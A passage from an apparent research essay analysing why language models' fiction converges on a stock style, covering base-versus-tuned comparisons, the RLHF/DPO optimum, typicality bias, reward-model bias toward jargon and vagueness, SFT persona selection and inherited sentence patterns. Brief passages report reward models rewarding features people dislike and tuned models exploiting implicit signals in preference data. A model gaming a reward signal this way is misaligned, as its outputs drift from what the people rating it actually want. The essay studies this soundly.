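| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

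Mahapatra's p-values are all above 0.25, but that doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that alignment training doesn't make the divergence worse. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if training had no effect. A high one means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large effect. The ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs. Treating the pairs as a sample and averaging the logarithms of their changes gives a typical increase of 2.9-fold, with a rough 95% interval from a halving to a seventeenfold increase. Even if all four had increased, a simple test on the direction of change would have given p = 0.125.

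The averaging makes a significant result even harder to obtain. Suppose a t-test compares 24 markers before and after instruction tuning, and 23 of them don't change. The mean change then equals its standard error, so t is 1 and p is about 0.33, whether the remaining marker doubled or increased a thousandfold. The OLMo pair is close to this case, since headers contribute about 87 of the 104.60 in its instruct model's mean.

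That header figure is also fragile. The baseline for OLMo contains only about 13 headers in roughly 30 million tokens, possibly because converting web pages to plain text removes them. The instruct model writes slightly less than one header per thousand tokens, which is 2,097 times the baseline rate but would be only about 2.6 times the rate in the Pile. The Mistral pair has a different problem, since it compares a version 0.3 base model with a version 0.2 instruct model.

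Four pairs are too few to show that alignment makes no difference. To show that, a researcher would have to say in advance how small a change counts as negligible, then collect enough pairs that the whole interval lies within that range.

The markers also have little to do with fiction. Most of the large ratios come from headers, lists and stock phrases found in expository essays, and all 15 prompts ask for essays, on subjects such as remote work and cryptocurrency. Semicolons and dashes do matter in stories, but the baseline for semicolons is odd. The Pile has about six times as many semicolons as the OLMo baseline, presumably because it includes program code, so a model can appear to suppress them just by writing English.

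A comparison that covers many more kinds of writing points in the other direction. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) cut human texts from many genres in two, gave the first part to a model to continue, and compared the continuation with the real second part. They scored style with a method from the linguist Douglas Biber, which combines counts of linguistic features into dimensions such as how narrative a text is. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the texts behind the benchmark, reports that base models generally matched the human style better than instruction-tuned ones. The shifts away from human style varied by model and genre, so there was no single AI style. Because each prompt was part of a real text, the models were less likely to draw on the wrong kind of training text than they would be with a vague prompt.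 This makes the remaining difference between base and instruction-tuned models harder to attribute to context shift.

### Chat text in the corpus

A recent base model may have learned the assistant style from text written by assistants, and any study of such a model has to allow for this. Chatbot answers have spread across the web since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and developers also add them to training data on purpose, as with the example answers in Olmo 3's midtraining mix. If a base model converges after "Sure! Happy to help.", it may be imitating aligned models' answers in its training data. The habit would then come from those models' post-training, even though it appears before the base model has had any of its own.

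Chatbot text in the pretraining data probably doesn't explain why models compare time to a river. People made that comparison long before there were chatbots, and models also produced it from few-shot prompts that had no assistant-like wording. Chatbot text is a more plausible explanation for phrases such as "delve into", which Mahapatra found about 178 times as often in the output of the Llama 3.1 8B base model as in the Pile. Essays may use the phrase more often than other texts do, which would be context shift, or the model may have been trained on many chatbot essays.

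Pythia, the one base model in Mahapatra's comparison whose corpus predates ChatGPT, had a mean ratio of 1.13, compared with 2.9 to 12.4 for the four newer base models. Mahapatra also trained a model of the same size from scratch on part of the Pile. Its mean ratio was 0.63, and it wrote no headers and almost no bullet points in response to the same essay prompts. If context shift alone explained the higher ratios, these two models should have shown them too. But both have only 410 million parameters, less than half as many as the next smallest model, and may have been too weak to recognise what the prompts were asking for. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of corpus age from that of model size.

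In the same experiments, Mahapatra tried to correct the style during pretraining by adding a reward for less predictable output. The strongest version brought the mean ratio to 0.78, closer to 1, and produced more varied text. It also raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, from 48 to 787. At that level, the variety could be mostly noise.

A cleaner approach is to pretrain on text from before chatbots existed. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They filtered out the stamps, web addresses and catalogue notes that modern libraries leave in scanned books. If this base model also called time a river or a thief in most of its metaphors, chat text couldn't be the reason, but nobody seems to have tested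 this.

Luo and colleagues argue that ordinary instruction data would bring modern language back into such a model, even if the data mentioned no modern facts. They therefore built each example answer almost entirely from words in the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words. If they are right that the examples carry their own style, SFT does more than bring out the style a model learned in pretraining.

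### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct test of a pretraining explanation is to change the training data at that stage and see whether the style changes. A few studies have done this, but none was designed to explain the style of chatbot fiction.

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trained two versions of BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words, on two billion words each. One version was trained only on Wikipedia, while a quarter of the other's text came from novels on Smashwords, a site for self-published books. They generated 50 sentences with the version trained partly on novels. About half contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. The Wikipedia version's sentences were about elections, nests and chart positions.

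Roland and So also looked for the passages in unseen novels that the second version predicted much better than the first. Every such passage had several characters, and nearly all came from a turning point or a climax. In one, a man in a romance clenches his jaw and the heroine reads his feelings from it. So a model can learn a particular kind of popular fiction from its corpus, including the gestures, without any preference tuning. BERT is much smaller than current models and works differently, and Roland and So classified the sentences by reading them. We can therefore infer little about a modern system from the size of the effect.

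In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a Norwegian model with 7 billion parameters, then continued its training separately on nine sets of books and newspapers. Fiction was the only addition that lowered the average benchmark score, by 1.40%, but it produced a model that excelled at generating diverse text. They measured style crudely, by word repetition, sentence length and the share of long words, and had no benchmark for creative writing.

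For period style, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared two 13-billion-parameter base models from the Talkie family, one trained on text from before 1931 and the other on web text. Each question specified a historical source, such as a kind of author and a year, and tested whether the model gave the genuine answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. When the task was to write a short passage, the historical model did so 24.9% of the time and the web model 13.6%. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the figures were 39.5% and 18.2%. These scores reflect both knowledge and style, because a wrong answer could have the wrong facts or the wrong style.

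The historical model's results on those two tasks fell only slightly after instruction tuning, to 23.8% and 37.4%. By this measure, most of what the model had learned from the old corpus survived post-training. But a model can assign a high probability to a sentence in a period style and still not write one when asked. Underwood and colleagues found that historical models led when scored by probability but could not compete with commercial models in free writing.

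De la Rosa and colleagues also fine-tuned their main models on nearly 5,000 Norwegian instructions. This seemed to narrow the gap in overall score between models that had seen the copyrighted books and newspapers and models that had not. They didn't fine-tune their fiction-trained model this way, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would also narrow a difference in how the models tell stories.

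## How could preference tuning produce it?

Preference tuning changes a model more when the reward strongly favours one kind of answer and the developer penalises change only lightly. The formula relating these factors implies that a preference too slight for any single rater to notice can change a model's writing considerably.

### From reward to probability

Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the model gave to answer y after prompt x before preference tuning. Researchers call this earlier model the reference model. RLHF looks for a new model π that maximises

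average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the new model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge, so β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference.

For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the sum over all answers of

π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

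where r(y) is the reward. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one answer tells the bus driver's story in a hushed, ornate style and another tells it plainly. Z(x) cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, and taking logarithms leaves a sum:

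log-odds after tuning = log-odds in the reference model + (r_ornate − r_plain)/β.

If the reference model favours the ornate version 55:45, its log-odds are ln(55/45) = 0.20. If the tuned model favours it 80:20, its log-odds are ln(80/20) = 1.39, so preference tuning has added 1.19.

The shift of 1.19 can be converted into a rate of human preference. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters choose answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). If β is 0.1, a shift of 1.19 requires a reward difference of only 0.119, which means raters choose the ornate version 53% of the time. If β is 1, they would have to choose it about 77% of the time.

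The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for the selection task in *Style over Story*. Options about tone and mood made up about 3.1 of 20 picks, compared with one expected by chance, a shift of roughly 1.25 in log-odds. At a β of 0.1, a 53:47 preference among raters would again be enough to produce this shift, assuming the model picked at random before preference tuning and each pick counted as a separate answer. Nobody seems to have measured whether raters prefer story plans built on mood.

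### The reference model and the unfinished optimum

The 0.20 in the example may not come from pretraining, because DPO normally measures change from the SFT model, as Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*. The base model might have chosen the ornate version 30% of the time, and SFT might have raised that to 55%. The formula isolates the effect of preference tuning but can't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT.

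Real training also may not reach the optimum. Developers train for a limited time on a limited set of pairs, and a reward model can be badly wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model, but its loss depends only on how much the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's has changed from the reference model. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability may then go to answers that no rater saw.

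### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the reward predictably favours familiar text because people tend to prefer it. They cite psychological research finding that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + noise,

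where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the typicality bias. The probability that a pretrained model gives to an answer serves as the measure of how typical it is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

Preference tuning therefore raises the reference distribution to a power greater than 1. If α is twice β, the power is 3, and two equally good answers whose probabilities are 55:45 in the reference model end up at 55³:45³, or about 65:35. Reaching 80:20 through typicality alone would take a power of about 7. Answers that start out tied stay tied. Between two individual answers of equal quality, typicality bias can thus amplify a tendency in the reference model but can't create or reverse one.

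A style is a group of answers, though, so its share after cubing depends on how its probability is divided among them. If the plain style's 45% belongs to one stock version of the story, while the ornate style's 55% is split among 11 versions with 5% each, cubing gives the single plain version nearly 99% of the probability. So the bias favours whichever style has the most predictable examples. It would push models towards ornate prose only if that prose is formulaic.

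The derivation uses one model both as the measure of typicality and as the reference. If raters' sense of the familiar resembles the base model but the reference is the SFT model, the tuned model's log-odds equal the SFT model's log-odds, plus α/β times the base model's, plus the difference in merit divided by β. The raters' preferences could then bring back a habit that SFT had removed. For example, if two options have equal merit, the SFT model is at 50:50, the base model is at 55:45 and α is twice β, the tuned model ends up at about 60:40.

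### How strong is the bias?

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset of assistants' answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from the largest Llama 3.1 base model and 0.65 with those from the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47.

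This is good evidence that ratings rise with typicality, but weaker evidence that people reward familiarity. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or relevance, and a muddled answer is likely to be both improbable and unhelpful. The result also may not apply to stories, since the rated texts were assistants' replies to ordinary requests and a story has no correctness rating to hold constant.

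The estimates don't supply the power in the formula either, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 200-token answers, an estimate of 0.57 on the per-token scale is about 0.003 on the whole-answer scale. With β at 0.1, the power is then 1.03, which barely changes a 55:45 split. Using 0.57 without converting it would give a power of 6.7 and a split of 79:21. The theory predicts a direction, but these data don't establish the size of the effect in creative writing.

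The group also measured how often five base models gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in four preference datasets. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. Each came from 2,500 pairs, so the lowest is within sampling error of chance. GPT-4, rather than people, annotated one of the datasets. Still, most of the rates show that base models tend to favor the same answers as the preference data, as amplification requires.

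*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) finds the matching pattern in models' output, which is more predictable than professional writers' text. The gap already exists in base models, but for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the ratio that measures it rose from 2.21 in the base version to 3.90 after instruction tuning. The study calls post-training the "primary amplifier rather than sole cause". Its comparison covers post-training as a whole, so SFT could account for part of the rise. Li and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kirk and colleagues that finds less variety after RLHF than after SFT.

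### Getting the variety back with a prompt

If preference tuning only sharpens a distribution, the rarer answers are still in the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover them by asking the model for five answers and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They compared this with asking for one answer at a time and asking for five answers without probabilities. The scores below, averaged across models, measure how much the answers differ in meaning, with a maximum of 100.

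| Task | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

A plain list accounts for about 60% of the gain for stories and nearly 90% for jokes. Human judges, however, found almost no gain from the plain list for stories. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, they rated pairs of stories 2.74 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.76 for the plain list and 3.06 for the version with probabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the stories' quality slightly lower with probabilities (56.5) than one at a time (59.3).

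However, a later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers within 100 attempts when asked plainly and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. These questions are very different from fiction, but the results cast doubt on the idea that asking for probabilities is what increases diversity.

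The variety recovered by prompting for several answers shows that aligned models can still produce answers they otherwise rarely give. It doesn't show that typicality bias made those answers rare, because any process that concentrated probability on one answer would leave the others available to such a prompt.

### What raters favour

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of raters' tastes in scientific prose. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. The tuned model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with about 4 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

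Comparing the two models can't show which part of post-training is responsible. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible source because instruction tuning isn't known to cause overuse of words. That assumption is doubtful because the example answers used in instruction tuning often come from other aligned models.

Juzek and Ward therefore tested raters directly. They had the tuned Llama model write many versions of the same abstracts, then selected 30 pairs that matched in length but differed in how many favoured words they contained. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire such raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless participants. People chose the version with more favoured words 52.4% of the time.

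In the formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096. At a β of 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of the wordier version by 2.6, turning an even split into 72:28. This is the mechanism Juzek and Ward have in mind, in which training amplifies a preference that is barely visible in any one judgment.

The evidence for the 52.4% is weaker than the main test's p < 0.01 implies. That test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and all the ratings concern the same 30 pairs. A second model allows for this, but the published test compares the average with zero instead of 50%. Comparing the same figures with 50% gives a z of about 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.13. The preference may well be real, and a larger set of pairs would settle the question.

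"Nuanced" fits this explanation poorly. Its use increased more than any other word's, about 84-fold, although the base model had used it only once or twice. For preference tuning alone to cause a rise of that size at a β of 0.1, raters would have needed to choose the version with the word about 61% of the time. In the pairs where it appeared, they chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the wordier version in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have become conspicuous enough to put people off. Raters a few years earlier might have liked it, or the model might have learned it from example answers.

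They also suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Someone rating 50 stories could treat a quiet opening or an unexpected simile the same way, but this experiment included no fiction.

### What reward models add

A reward model can exaggerate the preferences it learns from raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) tested this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the results to weaken it again, so both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models and three commercial LLM judges rated the same pairs.

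On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices, so people mildly disliked them, and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. They matched people's choices fairly closely on list formatting, which both strongly preferred.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it, and the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one used it. In ordinary data, an answer with jargon may also be more thorough or more accurate. A reward model that can't easily judge accuracy may learn to reward the jargon, even though people don't like it when the answers are otherwise equal.

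An intervention supports this account. The group added training pairs in which the worse answer had an exaggerated version of a feature, then trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, while their scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed. For list formatting and flattery, disagreement rose slightly because the correction went too far. So the choice of training pairs controls which features a reward model scores highly, at least for features a developer knows to look for.

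The queries were ordinary questions and opinions, so they don't show how well reward models judge fiction. But stories can be vague too. A sentence about "the weight of everything unsaid" suits almost any scene and is hard to fault, much like a broad claim in an expository answer. If readers often prefer stories that contain such sentences, but for other reasons, a reward model could learn to favour the sentences themselves, and the r in the formula would then include a preference that no reader has.

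### Changing the training objective

If preference tuning narrows a model's writing, a different objective should narrow it less. Chung and colleagues tested this on stories from a Reddit forum where many users answer the same writing prompt and readers vote on the results. They measured each story's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories written to the same prompt. They then multiplied each pair's DPO loss by the winning story's deviation, so the model learned more from unusual winners than conventional ones.

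If either story in a pair could win, the weights change the optimum by multiplying the odds that one beats the other by the ratio of their deviations. This is equivalent to adding the logarithm of each story's deviation to its reward. A story with a 10% larger deviation than its rival gains about 0.095 in reward relative to it, almost exactly enough to cancel a 52.4% preference for the rival. The method therefore counteracts typicality bias, although Chung and colleagues did not set out to test that theory.

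They applied the same weights to ORPO, which combines imitation of the better answer with a preference term. ORPO starts from the base model and has no reference model, so the formula above doesn't describe it. With either method, variety in both meaning and style rose and quality fell only slightly. Their best model, a Llama 3.1 8B trained with the weighted DPO, nearly matched the human stories in variety and was similar to GPT-4o in quality. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in variety and a 5% loss on a Reddit-based quality score.

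The comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the training objective, so it shows that how a developer weights preferences affects how varied a model's stories are. But a remedy doesn't have to act on the original cause. These models also learned from human stories and readers' votes, whereas commercial preference data often consists of model-written answers judged by a model, and may contain few unusual winners to learn from. The method also needs several stories per prompt. When there were too few, quality dropped, although a small change to the objective or better stories fixed this.

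Other groups have also obtained more variety. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) kept the same objective but changed the data. Its 3,000 preference pairs, chosen for variety and controlled for length, made the output of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 more varied in both wording and meaning. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) added measures of creativity to the objective and used more than 200,000 human responses from psychological tests of creativity. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward quality and variety of meaning together. The lack of variety can't be a fixed product of the pretraining corpus if so many changes to preference tuning reduce it, one of them with just 3,000 pairs.

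That inference doesn't apply to *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), which continues pretraining on varied creative writing before applying reinforcement learning. The paper argues that the extra pretraining is needed because reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. The combined effect of the two steps can't show which stage had limited the model's range.

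The recovered variety may also be shallow. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examines stories' emotional arcs and types of opening, which standard measures tend to miss. Variety in both still collapsed in a model trained with methods meant to preserve it. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the model exploits implicit signals in the preference data, which training then amplifies.

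The log-deviation bonus suggests why this could happen. Two stories can be far apart in an embedding because one is about a bus driver and the other about a lighthouse keeper, even if both open with weather and end in quiet acceptance. A measure based on subject matter counts them as different and does nothing to vary their endings. If raters even slightly prefer quiet acceptance, the reward can keep pushing every story towards it. A developer who wants varied endings would have to measure endings specifically, and do the same for each other pattern.

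### Why laboratories might leave it alone

Nathan Lambert, first author of the Tülu 3 report, thinks the problem lies as much in developers' incentives as in their methods. In *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that laboratories could train models to write much better but have little reason to. Style competes with helpfulness, honesty and clarity in preference training, and it is harder to measure than any of them. People who write or rate training data are often paid per item, which discourages them from spending time on a rich or difficult answer. Developers also train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, but Lambert thinks the best writing takes a clear position.

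He also argues that aggregate preferences suppress quirks, and the reward formula shows how they could. Suppose half the raters love a wry narrator and the other half dislike one just as much. Their choices split evenly between the wry narrator and a neutral one, so the reward difference is zero. If everyone slightly prefers a gentle, reflective narrator to the neutral one, that narrator gets a small positive reward, which becomes a large advantage when divided by a small β. Training on pooled judgments can therefore favour a voice that everyone slightly prefers over one that many readers love.

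Lambert's commercial example is GPT-4.5. He says this OpenAI model wrote slightly better prose but soon disappeared because it was slow and expensive to run. He also says that no company will give up performance in mathematics or code for better writing, since companies make their money from other uses.

Lambert has trained such models, so his opinion is informed, but he gives no measurements. He believes that almost all of the familiar chatbot style comes from post-training, but he doesn't separate preference tuning from SFT. His argument also explains blandness better than ornament. Busy users who want information quickly should reward plain sentences, so if preference tuning also produces hushed, simile-heavy fiction, raters or reward models must score stories by a different standard than other answers.

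## What do the example texts used after pretraining contribute?

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on a much smaller and more uniform set of texts. It uses no raters or reward, so the model can pick up a style that the example answers share whether or not readers like it.

### Teaching a style or selecting one

SFT may teach the model a style that it would rarely or never have produced before. Or the base model may already be able to write in many styles, and the examples only indicate which one to use. In that case, a developer who dislikes the resulting style might be able to change it with a few hundred well-chosen examples. If SFT teaches the style, the developer may have to replace most of the data.

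Selection can be written as an update of probabilities. If k is a kind of author whose writing the base model can predict, and each example i pairs a request xᵢ with an answer yᵢ, then

P(k | examples) ∝ P(k) × Πᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, k).

Suppose the base model gives a gentle, literary storyteller a weight of 1 in 1,000, and each example answer is 10% more probable under this storyteller than under the alternatives. After 100 examples, the storyteller's odds have grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and its weight is about 93%. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation exactly, but the calculation shows how a small set of examples could determine how a model tells stories, even if none of them is a story.

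Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this idea to AI assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. In their model, each training example counts as evidence about the Assistant and raises the weight of characters who would have answered that way. In one illustration, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance giving the number of US states as 38. The training examples had supplied only the bird names, so the other details of the period must have come from what the model had already learned.

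Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from work that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how assistant-like its current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. They caution that researchers may find reused features easier to interpret than new ones, which would make selection look more common than it is. Anthropic adds in its short summary of the post, *persona selection model*, that models with longer post-training may become less persona-like.

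For fiction, the theory suggests that a model asked for "a story" writes what a helpful, inoffensive professional would write for a stranger. That could well be a gentle story with a quiet ending, but nobody seems to have tested the theory on fiction.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) provided earlier support for selection in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They collected aligned models' answers to 1,000 requests and, at each position, gave the base model the same request and partial answer. On average, the aligned model's next token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were largely stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals. Two of the three aligned models had been trained with SFT but not RLHF, and their results were similar to the third's. The paper also found that a strong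 base model with three example answers in its prompt could match or beat some aligned models on the paper's benchmark.

They concluded that tuning mainly changes style and that knowledge comes from pretraining. That makes tuning more important for a question about style. The method also understates the change. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking!", the base model is continuing an assistant's text and will rank much of what follows highly. Even so, at the reported rate, a 700-token story would contain about 55 tokens that the base model ranked below third, and each could change the story's direction. Ranks also don't show lost variety. If "lighthouse" were the base model's first choice with a probability of 5% and the aligned model's with 60%, the token would count as unchanged.

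### Sentence patterns pass from one model to another

A better way to find out what the examples contribute is to keep the starting model fixed and change which model wrote them. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They fine-tuned starting models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each on answers from one "teacher" (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3 8B). To compare syntax rather than subject matter, they replaced every word in the models' output with its part of speech and counted sequences of three to five, so "the old man sighed" and "the wet dog barked" count as the same sequence.

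The fine-tuned models reproduced their teachers' characteristic patterns, regardless of which model they started from. The group's method identified the right teacher from these patterns alone for 18 of 19 models trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the true teacher wasn't among the candidates, the method didn't select any of the others. So the example texts change a model's syntax, and the change depends on which teacher wrote them.

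The starting models may already have been able to produce all these patterns, in which case SFT only changed how often they did so. But these models predate the release of GPT-OSS, so none of them can have learned its particular mixture of patterns during pretraining. Selection would then mean combining familiar patterns into a new style, which is hard to distinguish from teaching.

Jang and colleagues also found that the teacher's patterns persist through later training. In 13 publicly released series of checkpoints, the patterns appeared with SFT and remained detectable at every later checkpoint, through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. They also examined 12 models that other groups had built on students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and traced all 12 back to R1 on both mathematical and conversational prompts. Later training didn't consistently strengthen the resemblance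 to R1, which grew in seven of the 12 models on one set of mathematical prompts and in three on another. However, further SFT on other texts can completely hide an earlier teacher's patterns.

None of these tests used fiction. They show that syntax can pass from one model to another through example answers, but showing that narrative voice does too would require a similar test on stories.

### Tracing the lighthouse to its training data

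Hamilton and Mimno's study of lighthouse stories is the most detailed attempt to trace a habit of model-written fiction to training examples. The 20,000 stories came in equal numbers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and Olmo 3 7B Think. Another model extracted the characters' names, their jobs and the settings. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least half the models used, then applied a statistical cut-off to find the most common. The resulting 11 "core" words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven jobs (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place, the lighthouse. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories.

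"Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the stories, compared with 2.7 in a corpus of 2,700 contemporary novels and 52.7 in the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data. But the first figure pools four models whose favourite names differ. Gemini's stories contain "Elias" about 10,750 times per million words and Claude's only nine. GPT's favourite is "Mara", and Olmo's is "Elara". For a fair comparison with Olmo's training data, only Olmo's own stories should count:

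| Word | Novels | Olmo 3 pretraining fiction | Olmo 3 post-training fiction | Olmo 3's own stories | Own stories ÷ post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 17 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 4 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 61 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 71 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 194 |

(All rates are per million words.)

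"Elara", "Elias" and "Mara" rank in the same order of frequency in the post-training data and in Olmo's stories, but the gaps between them are much larger in the stories. "Elara" is about twice as common as "Elias" in the data and over seven times as common in the stories. "Elias" is 2.4 times as common as "Mara" in the data and over ten times as common in the stories. In both cases, the ratio in the stories is about the ratio in the data raised to the power 2.7. A process that sharpens an existing distribution, as typicality bias would, could produce this pattern, although two ratios may agree by chance.

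This explanation fits the place ("lighthouse") and the job ("keeper") less well. The post-training fiction uses "lighthouse" only about twice as often as the pretraining fiction does, and it uses "keeper" less often, yet these two words increase the most in Olmo's stories. Overall word frequency in the training data therefore can't explain the habit.

The training stories might still explain the model's preference for lighthouses if lighthouses are common in responses to a particular kind of request. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and cartoons, whereas the experiment asked for a story without specifying a subject. Suppose that only 400 of the 78,958 training stories answered requests like that, and that half of those featured a lighthouse. Those 200 stories would be about 0.25% of the training stories, but a model that imitated its examples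 faithfully would put a lighthouse in half the stories it wrote for the experiment. Hamilton and Mimno don't report separate rates for such requests, but they have released the identifiers of the stories, so someone could calculate them.

They report that core words appear in 3.0% of the 68,674 SFT stories, 8.0% of the 6,876 DPO stories and 10.9% of the 3,408 stories in the reinforcement-learning data. The stages also contain different kinds of requests, so these rates alone don't show that the later stages teach models to write about lighthouses. The rate is 2.6% in stories derived from WildChat, where users often name the characters they want, and 20.4% in stories from one set of requests with several constraints.

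The developers' filtering may also have raised the last figure. While preparing their reinforcement-learning data, Ettinger and colleagues found more than 1,200 appearances each of Natsuki and Monika, two characters from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. They then limited every character to ten appearances. Removing fan fiction increases the share of all other stories, including those about lighthouses. In any case, reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to imitate the stories in its data.

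SFT also supplied about 70% of the stories with core words, despite its low rate. To find out how much these stories matter, a developer would have to remove them and retrain the model, which nobody has done. If the retrained model still wrote about lighthouses, they would have to come from another source.

### Whose style does Olmo 3 inherit?

Olmo 3's developers wrote few of its example answers themselves. For the Think model that Hamilton and Mimno tested, Ettinger and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer the WildChat requests, the source of most of the SFT stories. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, answered many of the requests that tested precise instruction-following. The DPO pairs came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and a small one, Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 32B also scored answers to open-ended requests during reinforcement learning.

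Like the GPT-4.1 answers in Olmo 3 Instruct's data, these answers could contain a mannerism that originated in another company's preference tuning. Comparing Olmo 3's checkpoints would then correctly show that the model picked up the mannerism during SFT, but would not reveal that preference tuning originally caused it.

Shared sources might also explain why models from four developers all write about lighthouses. The commercial companies don't disclose enough about their data for anyone to check, but the models use different names most often, which suggests that they didn't all learn from one set of stories.

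DPO passes on style in a less obvious way, because it learns from the difference between two answers. Suppose model A writes every preferred answer and model B every rejected one. Given answers y₁ and y₂, the probability that A wrote the first is

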